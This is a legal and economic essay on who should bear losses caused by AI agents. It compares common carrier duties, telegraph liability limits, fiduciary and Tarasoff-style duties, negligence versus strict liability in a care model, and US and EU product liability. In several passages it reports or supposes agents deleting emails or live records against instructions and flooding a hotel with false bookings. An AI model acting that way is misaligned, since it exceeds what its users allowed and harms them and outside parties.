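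A coding agent with access to a company's database comes closer to the case of the spoiled melons. Agents sometimes delete things against instructions. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. If a company gave an agent access to its customer database for a small repair and the agent deleted live records, at a cost of $400,000, backups and logs could show that the data was intact beforehand, as the shipper had to show for the melons. Under the rule for goods, the developer's most plausible excuse would be that the company was at fault for giving the agent too much access. If nobody could explain the deletion, the developer would pay under that rule, whereas the company would probably bear the loss under ordinary negligence.

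The goods rule exists because only the carrier can find out what went wrong. That reason applies only partly here, since the company has its own database logs and set the permissions itself. It could also have negotiated liability for the loss in its contract.

Both examples can harm people who have no relationship with the developer. When a bank reverses a fraudulent card payment, the loss may fall on the shop that sold the goods. The company's database might contain patients' medical records, and the agent could post them on a public website as easily as delete them. The shop and the patients are like the pedestrian in front of a streetcar. If carrier law were extended to software agents, they would still have only the claims that ordinary negligence allows.

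Two cases under North Carolina law show how much a carrier relationship matters. Mensing recovered from Uber because she was its passenger. The parents of a pedestrian killed by a driver for the delivery company DoorDash had no such relationship to rely on, and a federal court rejected their claim in 2023. JD Supra's *DeRose for Estate of DeRose v. DoorDash, Inc* summarises their argument that delivering food through an app was inherently dangerous, so DoorDash could not pass responsibility to an independent contractor. A cyclist who sued Waymo in June 2025 likewise pleaded a general duty of care in her *Complaint for Damages* (2025).

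A duty of highest care owed only to customers could skew developers' safety spending toward protecting those customers. Better braking and sensors protect people inside and outside a car, so a duty to passengers also benefits many pedestrians. Software safeguards can more easily protect customers without protecting anyone else. A spending limit protects the user but does nothing for a hotel whose booking system the agent floods with false reservations, so a developer would have more reason to pay for the limit than for a check on false bookings.

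### The telegraph companies

Courts faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century, when telegraph companies began to handle instructions with large sums at stake. The companies served the public, and senders could not watch the operators at work, but courts often declined to make them insurers of messages in the way railways were insurers of freight. California's Civil Code still excludes telegraphic messages from its definition of a common carrier.

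*Primrose v. Western Union Telegraph Company*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1894, is the best-known example. Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, paid $1.15 to send a coded telegram to his buyer in Kansas. The word "bay", which in his code meant that he had already bought, arrived as "buy". The buyer bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000. Western Union's printed terms limited its liability to the price of the telegram unless the sender paid 50% more to have the message repeated back and checked. The court enforced the limit, so Primrose could recover only $1.15.

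The court thought liability for telegrams should differ from liability for freight because a railway can learn roughly what a crate of goods is worth and set its charges accordingly, while a telegraph company receives only words and cannot tell how much a mistake will cost. Developers can make much the same argument, because a coding agent may be working on a hobbyist's website or a hospital's records for the same monthly fee. Western Union's terms also let customers, who knew the stakes, pay for more care. A developer could similarly charge extra to have a second system or a person review an agent's work before it takes effect.

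The comparison is less favourable to developers in other respects. Western Union's operators could not understand Primrose's code and did not need to, but an agent has to interpret a task to carry it out, so it will often have information about what is at stake. An agent also makes many of the decisions itself, whereas telegraph operators passed on decisions the customer had made. It may also have access to the customer's bank account, which a telegraph company usually did not.

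State courts disagreed over whether telegraph companies could limit liability for their own negligence. In 1910 Congress classed interstate telegraph companies as common carriers, yet the Supreme Court upheld their liability limits again in 1919 and 1921. Congress had allowed different rates for repeated and unrepeated messages. A legislature could therefore call AI developers common carriers without giving their customers anything like the protection freight shippers have.

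### Other duties based on a relationship

Recent proposals for agents have drawn on other legally recognised relationships. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, released as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026, covers agents that a person authorises to act on large online platforms. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), protect users' data and keep real-time records of what their agents do. They could not manage a user's affairs in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense or causes reasonably foreseeable harm. A provider that broke the rules could lose its registration or face FTC enforcement.

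The draft bill borrows from carrier law but applies it to platforms. Any platform with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to give authorised agents access on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. This resembles a railway's duty to serve all shippers, and it has little to do with how safely an agent behaves once it has access. The bill would hold the agent's provider to a standard of ordinary prudence, which is lower than a carrier's duty.

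Genasci Smith and colleagues would go further on loyalty. They want Congress to make developers and deployers fiduciaries, who must put users' interests first, as lawyers must with their clients. The duty would apply only while an agent acts with a user's authority, and would start in regulated fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, avoid steering users towards their own products when this harms the user, use the data only for the task unless the user consents to more, and get approval before certain high-stakes actions. They argue that legislation is necessary because courts are unlikely to find this duty in existing agency law, which requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions.

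Duties of loyalty and care address different failures. An AI travel agent that books an expensive hotel because its developer earns a commission may be disloyal even if the traveller arrives safely. An agent that sends a customer's savings to a fraudster may have no conflict of interest. A duty of loyalty would give the developer little extra reason to prevent the second failure, although the approval requirement might catch it. The duty would also be hard to enforce through lawsuits. An injured bus passenger knows about the injury, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that users usually cannot see that an agent has steered them and lose little when it does. They therefore recommend that developers and deployers also report serious incidents to the FTC.

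Neither proposal does much to protect third parties. A duty based on a special relationship could do more, because in some circumstances it requires one person to protect strangers from another. In the leading case, *Tarasoff*, a psychiatric outpatient told his doctors that he intended to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect identifiable people whom their patients seriously threaten. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now impose some such duty and 17 that permit therapists to warn.

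Lior suggests a similar but narrow duty for AI companies that learn a user is dangerous. Her main example is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June, after staff reviewed disturbing conversations, but had decided not to tell the police because it saw no evidence of immediate risk. Lior expects difficulties with any such duty, because staff may be poor at predicting violence, many threats name no victim, and a company that reported every alarming message would expose many harmless users to the authorities.

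This duty would matter most for agents when the danger comes from the user, as when someone directs a coding agent to break into a named company. If the agent causes harm through the developer's own carelessness, the developer has helped create the danger, and an injured stranger can already argue ordinary negligence. *Tarasoff* also requires reasonable care, so the duty would widen the group of people a developer must consider without demanding more care than negligence does.

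Treating developers as common carriers could also affect how much they monitor their agents. Lior warns that a broad duty triggered by knowledge might tempt companies to stop looking for dangerous behaviour, though she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. A carrier has less to gain from not looking, because a passenger can argue that the carrier should have inspected a broken seat even if nobody knew it was broken.

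## How much care each liability rule makes worthwhile

A heightened duty requires more care than ordinary negligence, but it does not always make a developer spend more on safety, because paying the expected damages is sometimes cheaper than meeting the standard. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) sets out the model economists use to analyze this choice and credits its main results to a 1973 article by J. P. Brown.

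### The care model

Let x be the amount a developer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss an accident would cause. More care makes an accident less likely, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of care and the harm from accidents, so the efficient level of care is the one that minimises their sum:

x + p(x)L

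The term p(x)L is the expected harm. For example, a 5 percent chance of a $100 million loss is an expected harm of $5 million.

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that could cause a $100 million accident. The developer can choose among five levels of care, each adding a precaution to the one before. The figures are invented, and dollar amounts are in millions.

| Spending on care | Precaution added | Accident risk | Expected harm | Total cost |
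|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | Testing before release | 5% | 5 | 6 |
| 2.5 | Live monitoring | 2.5% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | A second system that checks risky actions | 1.8% | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 7 | Staff approval of risky actions | 1% | 1 | 8 |

Spending $2.5 million on safety is efficient because live monitoring costs $1.5 million and prevents $2.5 million of expected harm, while the second system costs another $1.5 million and prevents only $0.7 million. At that level of spending, the agent still has a 1 in 40 chance of causing a $100 million accident.

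The American judge Learned Hand made a similar comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), reasoning that a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of injury multiplied by the loss. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, points out that the probability in this formula has to be the reduction in risk that the precaution achieves, because few precautions remove a risk entirely. Under the Hand formula, a developer would be negligent for skipping live monitoring but not for skipping the second system. Courts judge missing precautions rather than budgets, but since each precaution here has a price, a court that applied the formula correctly would in effect require $2.5 million of care.

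### Strict liability and ordinary negligence

In the model, a developer under strict liability pays for every accident its agent causes. This rule is closest to general strict liability, since strict product liability also requires proof of a defect. The developer's costs are the same as society's, so it chooses the level of care with the lowest total cost in the table, spending $2.5 million on care and expecting to pay $2.5 million in damages, for a total of $5 million.

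Under ordinary negligence with a $2.5 million standard, a developer that spends that much on care owes no damages and gains nothing by spending more. If it spent only $1 million, it would save $1.5 million on care but face $5 million in expected damages. It therefore takes the same care as under strict liability, at half the cost to itself. Victims bear the other $2.5 million of expected harm, so the developer has less reason to limit how widely it deploys the agent.

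Negligence also requires courts to know more. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm, but under negligence it must work out what care the developer took and what care would have been efficient. Shavell adds that courts cannot enforce precautions they cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, one such precaution might be how closely staff read the alerts from a monitoring system. A court can easily establish that the system was running, but would struggle to establish that staff had become careless about reading the alerts. Under strict liability, the developer is liable for the harm this carelessness causes, whether or not anyone can prove the carelessness.

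Weil identifies a related gap. Courts ask how carefully someone drove an SUV, but hardly ever whether they should have chosen a smaller car that is less dangerous to pedestrians. A developer makes a similar choice when it decides how much access to give an agent. Suppose that wider permissions would double the loss from an accident to $200 million. The efficient level of care would still be $2.5 million, with a total cost of $7.5 million, compared with $7.6 million at the next level. Under ordinary negligence, the developer would spend the same with or without the wider permissions, so it would choose them if customers paid anything extra for them. Under strict liability, they would cost it another $2.5 million in expected damages. A court could find that granting the wider permissions was itself careless, but it would have to judge how much they were worth to customers.

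### When courts require more than the efficient level

Now suppose the people at risk are customers and courts hold the developer to the heightened duty of a common carrier. If the courts require the $4 million level of care, the developer complies, because its best alternative, spending $2.5 million on care and paying for every accident, would cost $5 million in all. Customers' expected harm falls from $2.5 million to $1.8 million, but the extra care costs $1.5 million, more than the $0.7 million of harm it prevents.

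If courts require the $7 million level, the developer instead spends $2.5 million, accepts that a court will find it negligent after any accident, and pays $2.5 million in expected damages. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) notes in a footnote that injurers who find a standard too expensive to meet are in effect strictly liable. In this example, that happens once the standard rises above $5 million, the developer's total cost under strict liability. Raising the standard therefore increases spending up to $5 million, after which spending drops back to $2.5 million.

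This weakens the warning by the Arizona judges and Chief Justice Hecht of Texas that the heightened duty comes close to making a carrier an insurer. A carrier that pays for every accident still has reason to take efficient care. It wastes more money on precautions when the standard is somewhat too high and it complies than when the standard is impossibly high and it ignores it.

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of tort law whom Weil quotes, saw a possible advantage in letting injurers pay damages instead of complying, because it protects them from courts that underestimate the cost of precautions. This protection is only partial, because a developer would pay damages rather than meet a $7 million standard but would still meet a $4 million one, which costs less than the damages.

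### When only some victims recover

Many victims never collect damages. They may not know whose agent harmed them, as Hugging Face at first did not, or their losses may be too small to justify a lawsuit. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists the chance that an injurer will not be sued among four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better.

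Suppose that only half of victims recover, whatever care the developer took. The table compares the results, again in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Care if all recover | Developer's total cost | Care if half recover | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Negligence, standard of 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Heightened duty, standard of 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
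| Heightened duty, standard of 7 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |

Under strict liability, the developer now saves only 50 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents. Live monitoring still prevents $2.5 million of harm, but it saves the developer $1.25 million and costs $1.5 million, so the developer pays only for testing.

Ordinary negligence works better because meeting the standard removes all of the developer's liability. A developer that only tests expects to pay $2.5 million in damages, half of the $5 million of harm. Adding monitoring for $1.5 million avoids all of those damages. Meeting the $4 million standard would avoid the same damages but cost $3 million more than testing alone, so the developer would not meet it.

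With these figures, ordinary negligence produces efficient care as long as at least 30 percent of victims recover. Strict liability and the $4 million standard both fail if fewer than 60 percent do. But the share of victims who recover probably differs between rules, because negligence requires them to prove more. If 70 percent recovered under strict liability and 25 percent under negligence, strict liability would produce $2.5 million of care and negligence $1 million.

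Courts or legislatures could correct for the missing claims by increasing damages. If half of victims recover, doubling every award makes the developer's expected payments equal to the harm again, and under strict liability the developer spends $2.5 million on care. Doubling would also lead the developer to meet the $4 million standard again, and so to overspend.

### Which accidents a negligent developer pays for

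These results assume that a negligent developer pays for every accident, including those that proper care would not have prevented. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, compares this rule with one under which the defendant pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused. Calfee and Craswell note that courts often use the narrower rule when they know what would have happened with proper care, and sometimes make the defendant pay for all the harm when they can only estimate probabilities.

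The heightened duty has much less effect if the developer pays only for the harm that the required care would have prevented. Suppose courts require $4 million of care and the developer spends $2.5 million. The expected harm is $2.5 million, but $1.8 million of that would have occurred even with the required care, so the developer expects to pay $0.7 million. Its total cost is $3.2 million, less than the $4 million cost of complying. Victims would also find causation hard to prove. The missing precaution would have prevented only 28 percent of the accidents, so a victim with no better evidence would fail the usual more-likely-than-not test. Under the loss of chance approach that Herbosch proposes, the victim would recover 28 percent of the loss.

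Limiting damages to the extra harm also weakens ordinary negligence when few victims sue. If half of victims recover damages, a developer that only tests its agent expects to pay $1.25 million for the extra harm. With the $1 million cost of testing, its total is $2.25 million, which is less than the $2.5 million cost of meeting the standard, so it skips monitoring.

Courts may find it easier to apply the narrower measure to AI agents than to many other products, because a developer can sometimes rerun an incident with the missing safeguard in place, much as OpenAI tested how its public product's protections would have changed its models' behaviour. The result could help either side, although the developer would usually control both the model and the experiment.

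### Uncertain standards

A developer choosing its precautions today does not know how a jury will judge them years later. Calfee and Craswell show that this uncertainty can lead a company to spend too little or too much, even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

Let q(x) be the probability that a court will find care level x inadequate. A developer that pays for all the harm when negligent then minimises x + q(x)p(x)L. At the efficient level, another dollar of care prevents a dollar of expected harm. The developer saves only a fraction q(x) of that dollar, because it might have escaped liability anyway, and this gives it a reason to spend less. But the extra care also makes a court less likely to find it negligent at all, which gives it a reason to spend more. It overspends if

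−q′(x)p(x)L > 1 − q(x)

where q′(x) is the change in the probability of a negligence finding from one more dollar of care. The left side is what the developer gains by looking more careful, and the right side is its chance of escaping liability at the efficient level.

Suppose a jury is equally likely to require $1 million or $4 million of care. A developer that spends $1 million has a 50 percent chance of paying for $5 million of expected harm, so its total cost is $3.5 million. If it spends $2.5 million, it has the same chance of paying for $2.5 million of expected harm, for a total of $3.75 million. Meeting the higher standard would cost $4 million. The developer therefore spends only $1 million, even though the average of the two possible standards is the efficient $2.5 million.

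Suppose instead that the jury is more predictable. It requires $2.5 million of care half the time, $1 million a quarter of the time and $4 million a quarter of the time. Of the five levels of care, the developer chooses $2.5 million. This leaves a 25 percent chance that a court will find it negligent after an accident, and $625,000 in expected damages. If spending another $300,000 on documentation and outside audits reduced that chance to 5 percent, expected damages would fall by $500,000, so the developer would spend the money even if the documentation and audits prevented no accidents.

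Weil explains that small errors by courts, as in the second example, tend to push care above the efficient level, while large errors, as in the first, tend to push it below. Calfee and Craswell find that too little care is also most likely when the efficient precautions remove nearly all the risk, because the developer then has little liability left to avoid. Risk aversion pushes care up, because a company that fears a large loss will pay more to reduce the chance of liability. If a negligent company pays only for the extra harm its negligence caused, uncertainty can only reduce care in Calfee and Craswell's model, because falling slightly short of the standard costs the company very little.

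Later economists credit Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) with the finding that legal uncertainty can increase or decrease compliance. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, add that a small increase in uncertainty may barely change a company's precautions but still leave it noticeably worse off, because regulators become more likely to object to what it does. They think this helps explain why large companies lobby for clearer rules and will even accept less favourable ones in exchange for clarity.

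When the standard a jury will apply is uncertain, a heightened duty affects care by changing how likely jurors are to demand more of it. In the example where a jury might require $1 million or $4 million, if an instruction to apply "the highest degree of care" raised the chance of the higher standard from 50 to 90 percent, the developer would spend $4 million instead of $1 million. The improvement would be small, with total costs falling from $6 million to $5.8 million. Nobody knows how much such an instruction changes verdicts. Calfee and Craswell observed in 1985 that very little was known about how jury instructions affect the standard that juries apply.

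### Why carriers might owe more care

*The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (Landes and Posner, 1987) argues that tort law is best understood as a system for producing efficient investment in safety. If so, the carrier rule should exist because carriers' accidents justify more precautions than most accidents do. One possible reason is that a bus carries many people at once, so its crashes can do much more harm than a car's. In the model, raising the harm from an accident from $100 million to $300 million raises the efficient level of care from $2.5 million to $4 million.

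However, ordinary negligence would already require the $4 million in that case, which illustrates Levine's argument. The trial judge in *Frederick v. City of Detroit*, the 1963 case in which Michigan gave up the heightened duty, similarly told jurors that everyone owes due care and that it is "more difficult for a common carrier to measure up". On this view, the heightened duty reminds jurors how great the danger is, and it leads to wasteful precautions only if jurors demand more than the danger justifies.

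Shavell's 1980 article contains a different argument for a higher standard. A company that meets the ordinary standard does not pay for the harm that remains, so it sells too much of a risky service. Requiring extra care raises the price and reduces sales. But this argument applies to harm to strangers, and the heightened duty protects passengers. Passengers who know the risk already consider it when deciding whether to buy a ticket, so the ordinary standard is efficient. The argument would extend to passengers who underestimate the danger, and it might also apply to people who trust an agent more than they should.

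The rule for goods may be stricter because a carrier's conduct is hard to observe. A court quoted in *Carriers Of Passengers Part 5*, an extract from an old treatise on contracts, justified the rule as a way "to guard against both negligence and collusion". A shipper could not tell whether a thief had acted alone or with the carrier's help. Strict liability works better than a standard of care when courts cannot see how carefully someone behaved.

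A carrier's customers can do little to prevent accidents, whereas many users of AI agents can review a purchase or test a code change before it goes live. Suppose that losses fall on users, who could halve the accident risk at every level of developer care by spending $500,000 worth of their time checking risky actions. The total cost is then lowest when the developer spends $1 million on care and users check. Expected harm falls to $2.5 million, which brings the total to $4 million, compared with $5 million when users do nothing.

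Ordinary negligence can produce this result if courts recognise that the efficient standard of care for the developer is now $1 million. Users then bear the remaining losses, so they have good reason to check. If courts required $4 million of care instead, users would still check, but total costs would rise to $5.4 million. Under strict liability with no defence, users would expect full compensation and have no financial reason to check. The developer would spend $2.5 million again, bringing the total to $5 million. Adding a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to users who fail to take reasonable care, would return the total to $4 million. In practice, money does not fully make up for lost files or a bad injury, so users would take some care even if they expected compensation.

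The case for a carrier's duty is therefore weakest where users can easily supervise an agent and understand what they are approving. Weil would keep ordinary negligence for harm to people who deal voluntarily with the injurer, including bus and train passengers. Herbosch argues that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make informed decisions. In his view, a developer should not have to pay when a doctor treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis, whereas a passenger in an autonomous vehicle can do little about the risk. If users approve actions without understanding them, their checks prevent few accidents and the developer's efficient level of care moves back towards $2.5 million.

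Users have less reason to check an agent's work when someone else would bear the loss, such as a hotel that the agent floods with false bookings, so more of the care has to come from the developer.

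## How strict product liability is for AI agents

Strict product liability covers only harm from defective products, so how strict it is depends on what courts count as a defect.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from what its maker intended, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack in the glass. It has a design defect when the maker built it as planned but the plan was too dangerous. It has a warning defect when the seller left out instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe.

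Strict liability means that a maker is liable however careful it was. In most American states, it applies only to manufacturing defects. A bottler, for example, must pay for injuries from a cracked bottle even if it inspected every bottle with the best equipment. The policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that design defects could also bring strict liability for several decades, until the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement recommended a test closer to negligence. Warning claims usually depend on what dangers the seller knew or should have known about, which is close to asking whether it was careless.

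A manufacturing defect claim will rarely help someone harmed by an AI agent, because a developer's customers normally share the same model and courts treat a flaw shared by a whole product line as a design defect. An exception might arise if a developer designed its agent to ask before deleting files, but a faulty installation switched off that check for one customer. That customer could argue that the agent departed from its design, and the developer's careful release process would be no defence.

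### Two tests of a design

Most states judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. Under the Restatement's version of this risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. California is easier on plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes the state's standard jury instruction, under which the plaintiff must show only that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

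Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Some states use it alone or alongside the risk-utility test. California reserves it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience.

The two tests can give different answers when a company lets a coding agent into its customer database for a small repair and loses $400,000 because the agent deletes live records. Under the risk-utility test, the company could propose a design in which the agent asks a person before deleting anything. Suppose such deletions cost the developer's customers $6 million a year, and the approval step would prevent $4 million of that. If the step costs the developer $1 million and customers $2 million in interrupted work, it costs less than the harm it prevents, so the agent without it has a defective design. If the interruptions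 cost $5 million instead, the agent would not be defective under this test, and the company would bear its own loss from the same deletion.

Under the consumer expectations test, the company would not have to propose another design. Few people who ask for a small repair expect to lose their live records, so the company would probably win however much the developer had spent on safety. Its case would be weaker if it had asked the agent to "tidy up" the database. If agents delete files so often that sensible users keep backups, a jury might decide that an ordinary user expects some deletions, and developers could then avoid liability because their agents are unreliable.

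In the care model, a developer spends the same amount on safety under the risk-utility test as under ordinary negligence, because a design is defective only if it lacks a precaution that would prevent more harm than it costs. If jurors treated every accident as a failure to meet consumers' expectations, the developer would in effect face strict liability. When only half of victims recover damages, the developer would then take less care than under the risk-utility test.

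Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, sees a practical difference between the risk-utility test and negligence, because jurors evaluate the finished product under the first and the company's conduct under the second. This matters for AI models, whose behaviour emerges from training. If a developer tested an agent too little before releasing it, asking jurors about the cost of "an alternative design" addresses the complaint only indirectly. If the developer's staff ignored an alert about a customer's misuse, the design may not be flawed. Victims can often plead negligence as well, but a verdict that the design was not defective can undercut that claim. In one California case, the court held that General Motors could not have negligently designed a vehicle whose design was not defective.

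### Whether an agent is a product

These tests apply only if the agent is a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products, even when a game or film allegedly inspired violence.

The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way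 to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver.

Her distinction should help people harmed by AI agents. A chatbot does harm largely through its words, so a court has to separate the app's design from what the characters wrote. When an agent deletes records or buys the wrong goods, the harm comes from an action, and the developer would struggle to argue that the action is an idea. An agent that gives a user bad investment advice is closer to the chatbot.

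The ruling has limited force as a precedent because a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and the parties agreed to settle before an appeals court could review Conway's reasoning. In July 2025, Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, in a decision that the National Law Review cites. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google then agreed to settle several families' lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

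Lawsuits against OpenAI have again raised the question of whether ChatGPT is a product, but the 2026 rulings in them have been procedural. A California judge grouped several suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused challenges to the claims' legal basis. The title does not mean that the court has accepted ChatGPT as a product. On April 13, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a wrongful death suit that includes a strict liability claim, while a related state case proceeds. He doubted that the state case would resolve every issue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's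 *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Courts have disagreed about other software too. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue, while a federal judge in the same state treated some of the platforms' features as products. A Missouri appeal court held in 2025 that Lyft's app was a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, presents *Garcia* as an extension of the federal social media ruling, with judges now examining how a feature works rather than whether software as a whole can be a product. If that approach prevails, most agents that developers sell will probably count as products.

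### Bills that would make AI a product

Legislators could settle the matter by statute. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) is a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. It would classify the most powerful general-purpose models as products and their developers as the manufacturers, unless someone else altered a model substantially and unforeseeably. A developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. The bill would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto smaller businesses. It would give courts factors for judging defects, such as testing before release and mechanisms for human control, but it builds on each state's existing product law, so a claim could still be close to negligence.

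Vermont's H.792, *An act relating to liability standards for developers and deployers* (2026), goes further in that direction. As introduced in the Vermont General Assembly, it would classify generative and "high-impact" AI systems as products but make developers liable only for failing to exercise reasonable care. The injured person would have to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and that a feasible, practical alternative design existed. The bill addresses Ramakrishnan's worry about finished products by counting training data, testing and the method of release as part of the alternative design. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which ordinary product liability mostly excludes.

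Under the bill, courts would also presume that a system was not defective if its developer had tested and audited it, disclosed the risks, kept a detailed data sheet and mitigated foreseeable risks "to the extent possible". Read literally, that last condition requires more than reasonable care, so a developer might find it cheaper to defend its care in court than to qualify for the presumption. The bill would leave existing claims in place, so an injured person could still argue for a stricter standard under ordinary product law.

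One clause of H.792 looks like a drafting mistake. It would require the injured person to prove that the developer *had* accounted for foreseeable uses of the system, which a defendant would normally want to prove. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that statutes written for one technology tend to be brittle and to favour established companies, and that general rules such as tort law already adapt well enough. An error in one early draft is weak evidence for that view, but it illustrates the risk of writing statutes for one technology.

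U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would also classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A national rule would spare developers from working out which states treat their agents as products and let victims sue under the same standard wherever they live.

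### The European Union's directive

European law will be stricter than the risk-utility test, though it compensates fewer kinds of loss. Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it treats a product as defective if the product does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. An injured person does not have to show carelessness or propose another design.

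The directive lists software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning after release when they judge it. Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. A developer cannot use this defence if the defect came from its own later updates, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety, while the software was still within its control. Developers of online agents control them for as long as customers use them, so this responsibility lasts throughout that time.

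The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the developer does not comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

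A developer can also defend itself by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have known, regardless of what the developer knew. This defence would probably fail in an ordinary deletion case, because agents are widely known to sometimes delete files against instructions. It might succeed for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before, although member states can restrict the defence.

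Only individuals can claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A family could recover the cost of restoring a photo archive that an agent deleted. The company with the $400,000 loss could not recover anything. Neither could the customer who lost $3,000 when a shopping agent entered card details on a fake website, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

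### Harm that product liability misses

American product liability has a similar gap, since it mainly compensates for injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. Whether deleted records count as property is uncertain, and the contract between the company and the developer may decide the case before a court reaches that question. Ball notes that software companies still disclaim liability in their standard terms, as makers of physical products did until courts stopped enforcing those disclaimers.

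Negligence has the same gap. Ramakrishnan imagines a trained parrot that escapes and makes clever-sounding remarks about the stock market. Someone who loses money by acting on those remarks cannot sue the trainer, and existing law does not clearly distinguish the parrot from an AI agent that defrauds people. He proposes that developers have a new duty to take care not to release agents that commit fraud or other serious deliberate wrongs. As partial support, he cites a 2023 case in which New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider.

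Product liability also requires a sale or other commercial distribution, which is why it would not have helped Hugging Face. A developer that uses an unreleased agent to sell its other products has not distributed that agent, even if the agent harms the people it talks to. Nor has a developer distributed a dangerous model by storing it carelessly and letting a thief copy it. If a developer uses an internal model to monitor its public agents for misuse and the monitor misses a cyberattack, the developer's product liability might depend on whether the monitor is part of the product that customers bought. In a negligence case, a court can simply ask whether the developer monitored its agents with reasonable care.

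Openly released models are harder to classify. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for commercial reasons, such as drawing customers to its other services, a court could treat that as distribution. If the developer had no commercial motive, product liability would almost certainly not apply. Courts could extend it to such releases, but because the rule covers everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app with the model might then be liable for a defect in the model that they had no practical way to find or fix.

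Courts have allowed bystanders to bring product claims since the 1960s, but the law still concentrates on consumers. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case against the maker of fertiliser that someone had turned into a bomb. The federal appeal court rejected the claim partly because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A hotel flooded with false bookings by a traveller's AI agent could face the same argument if the traveller got the room they wanted. A test based on users' expectations does little to offset a developer's commercial reasons to favour its users over strangers.

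### A malfunction doctrine within negligence

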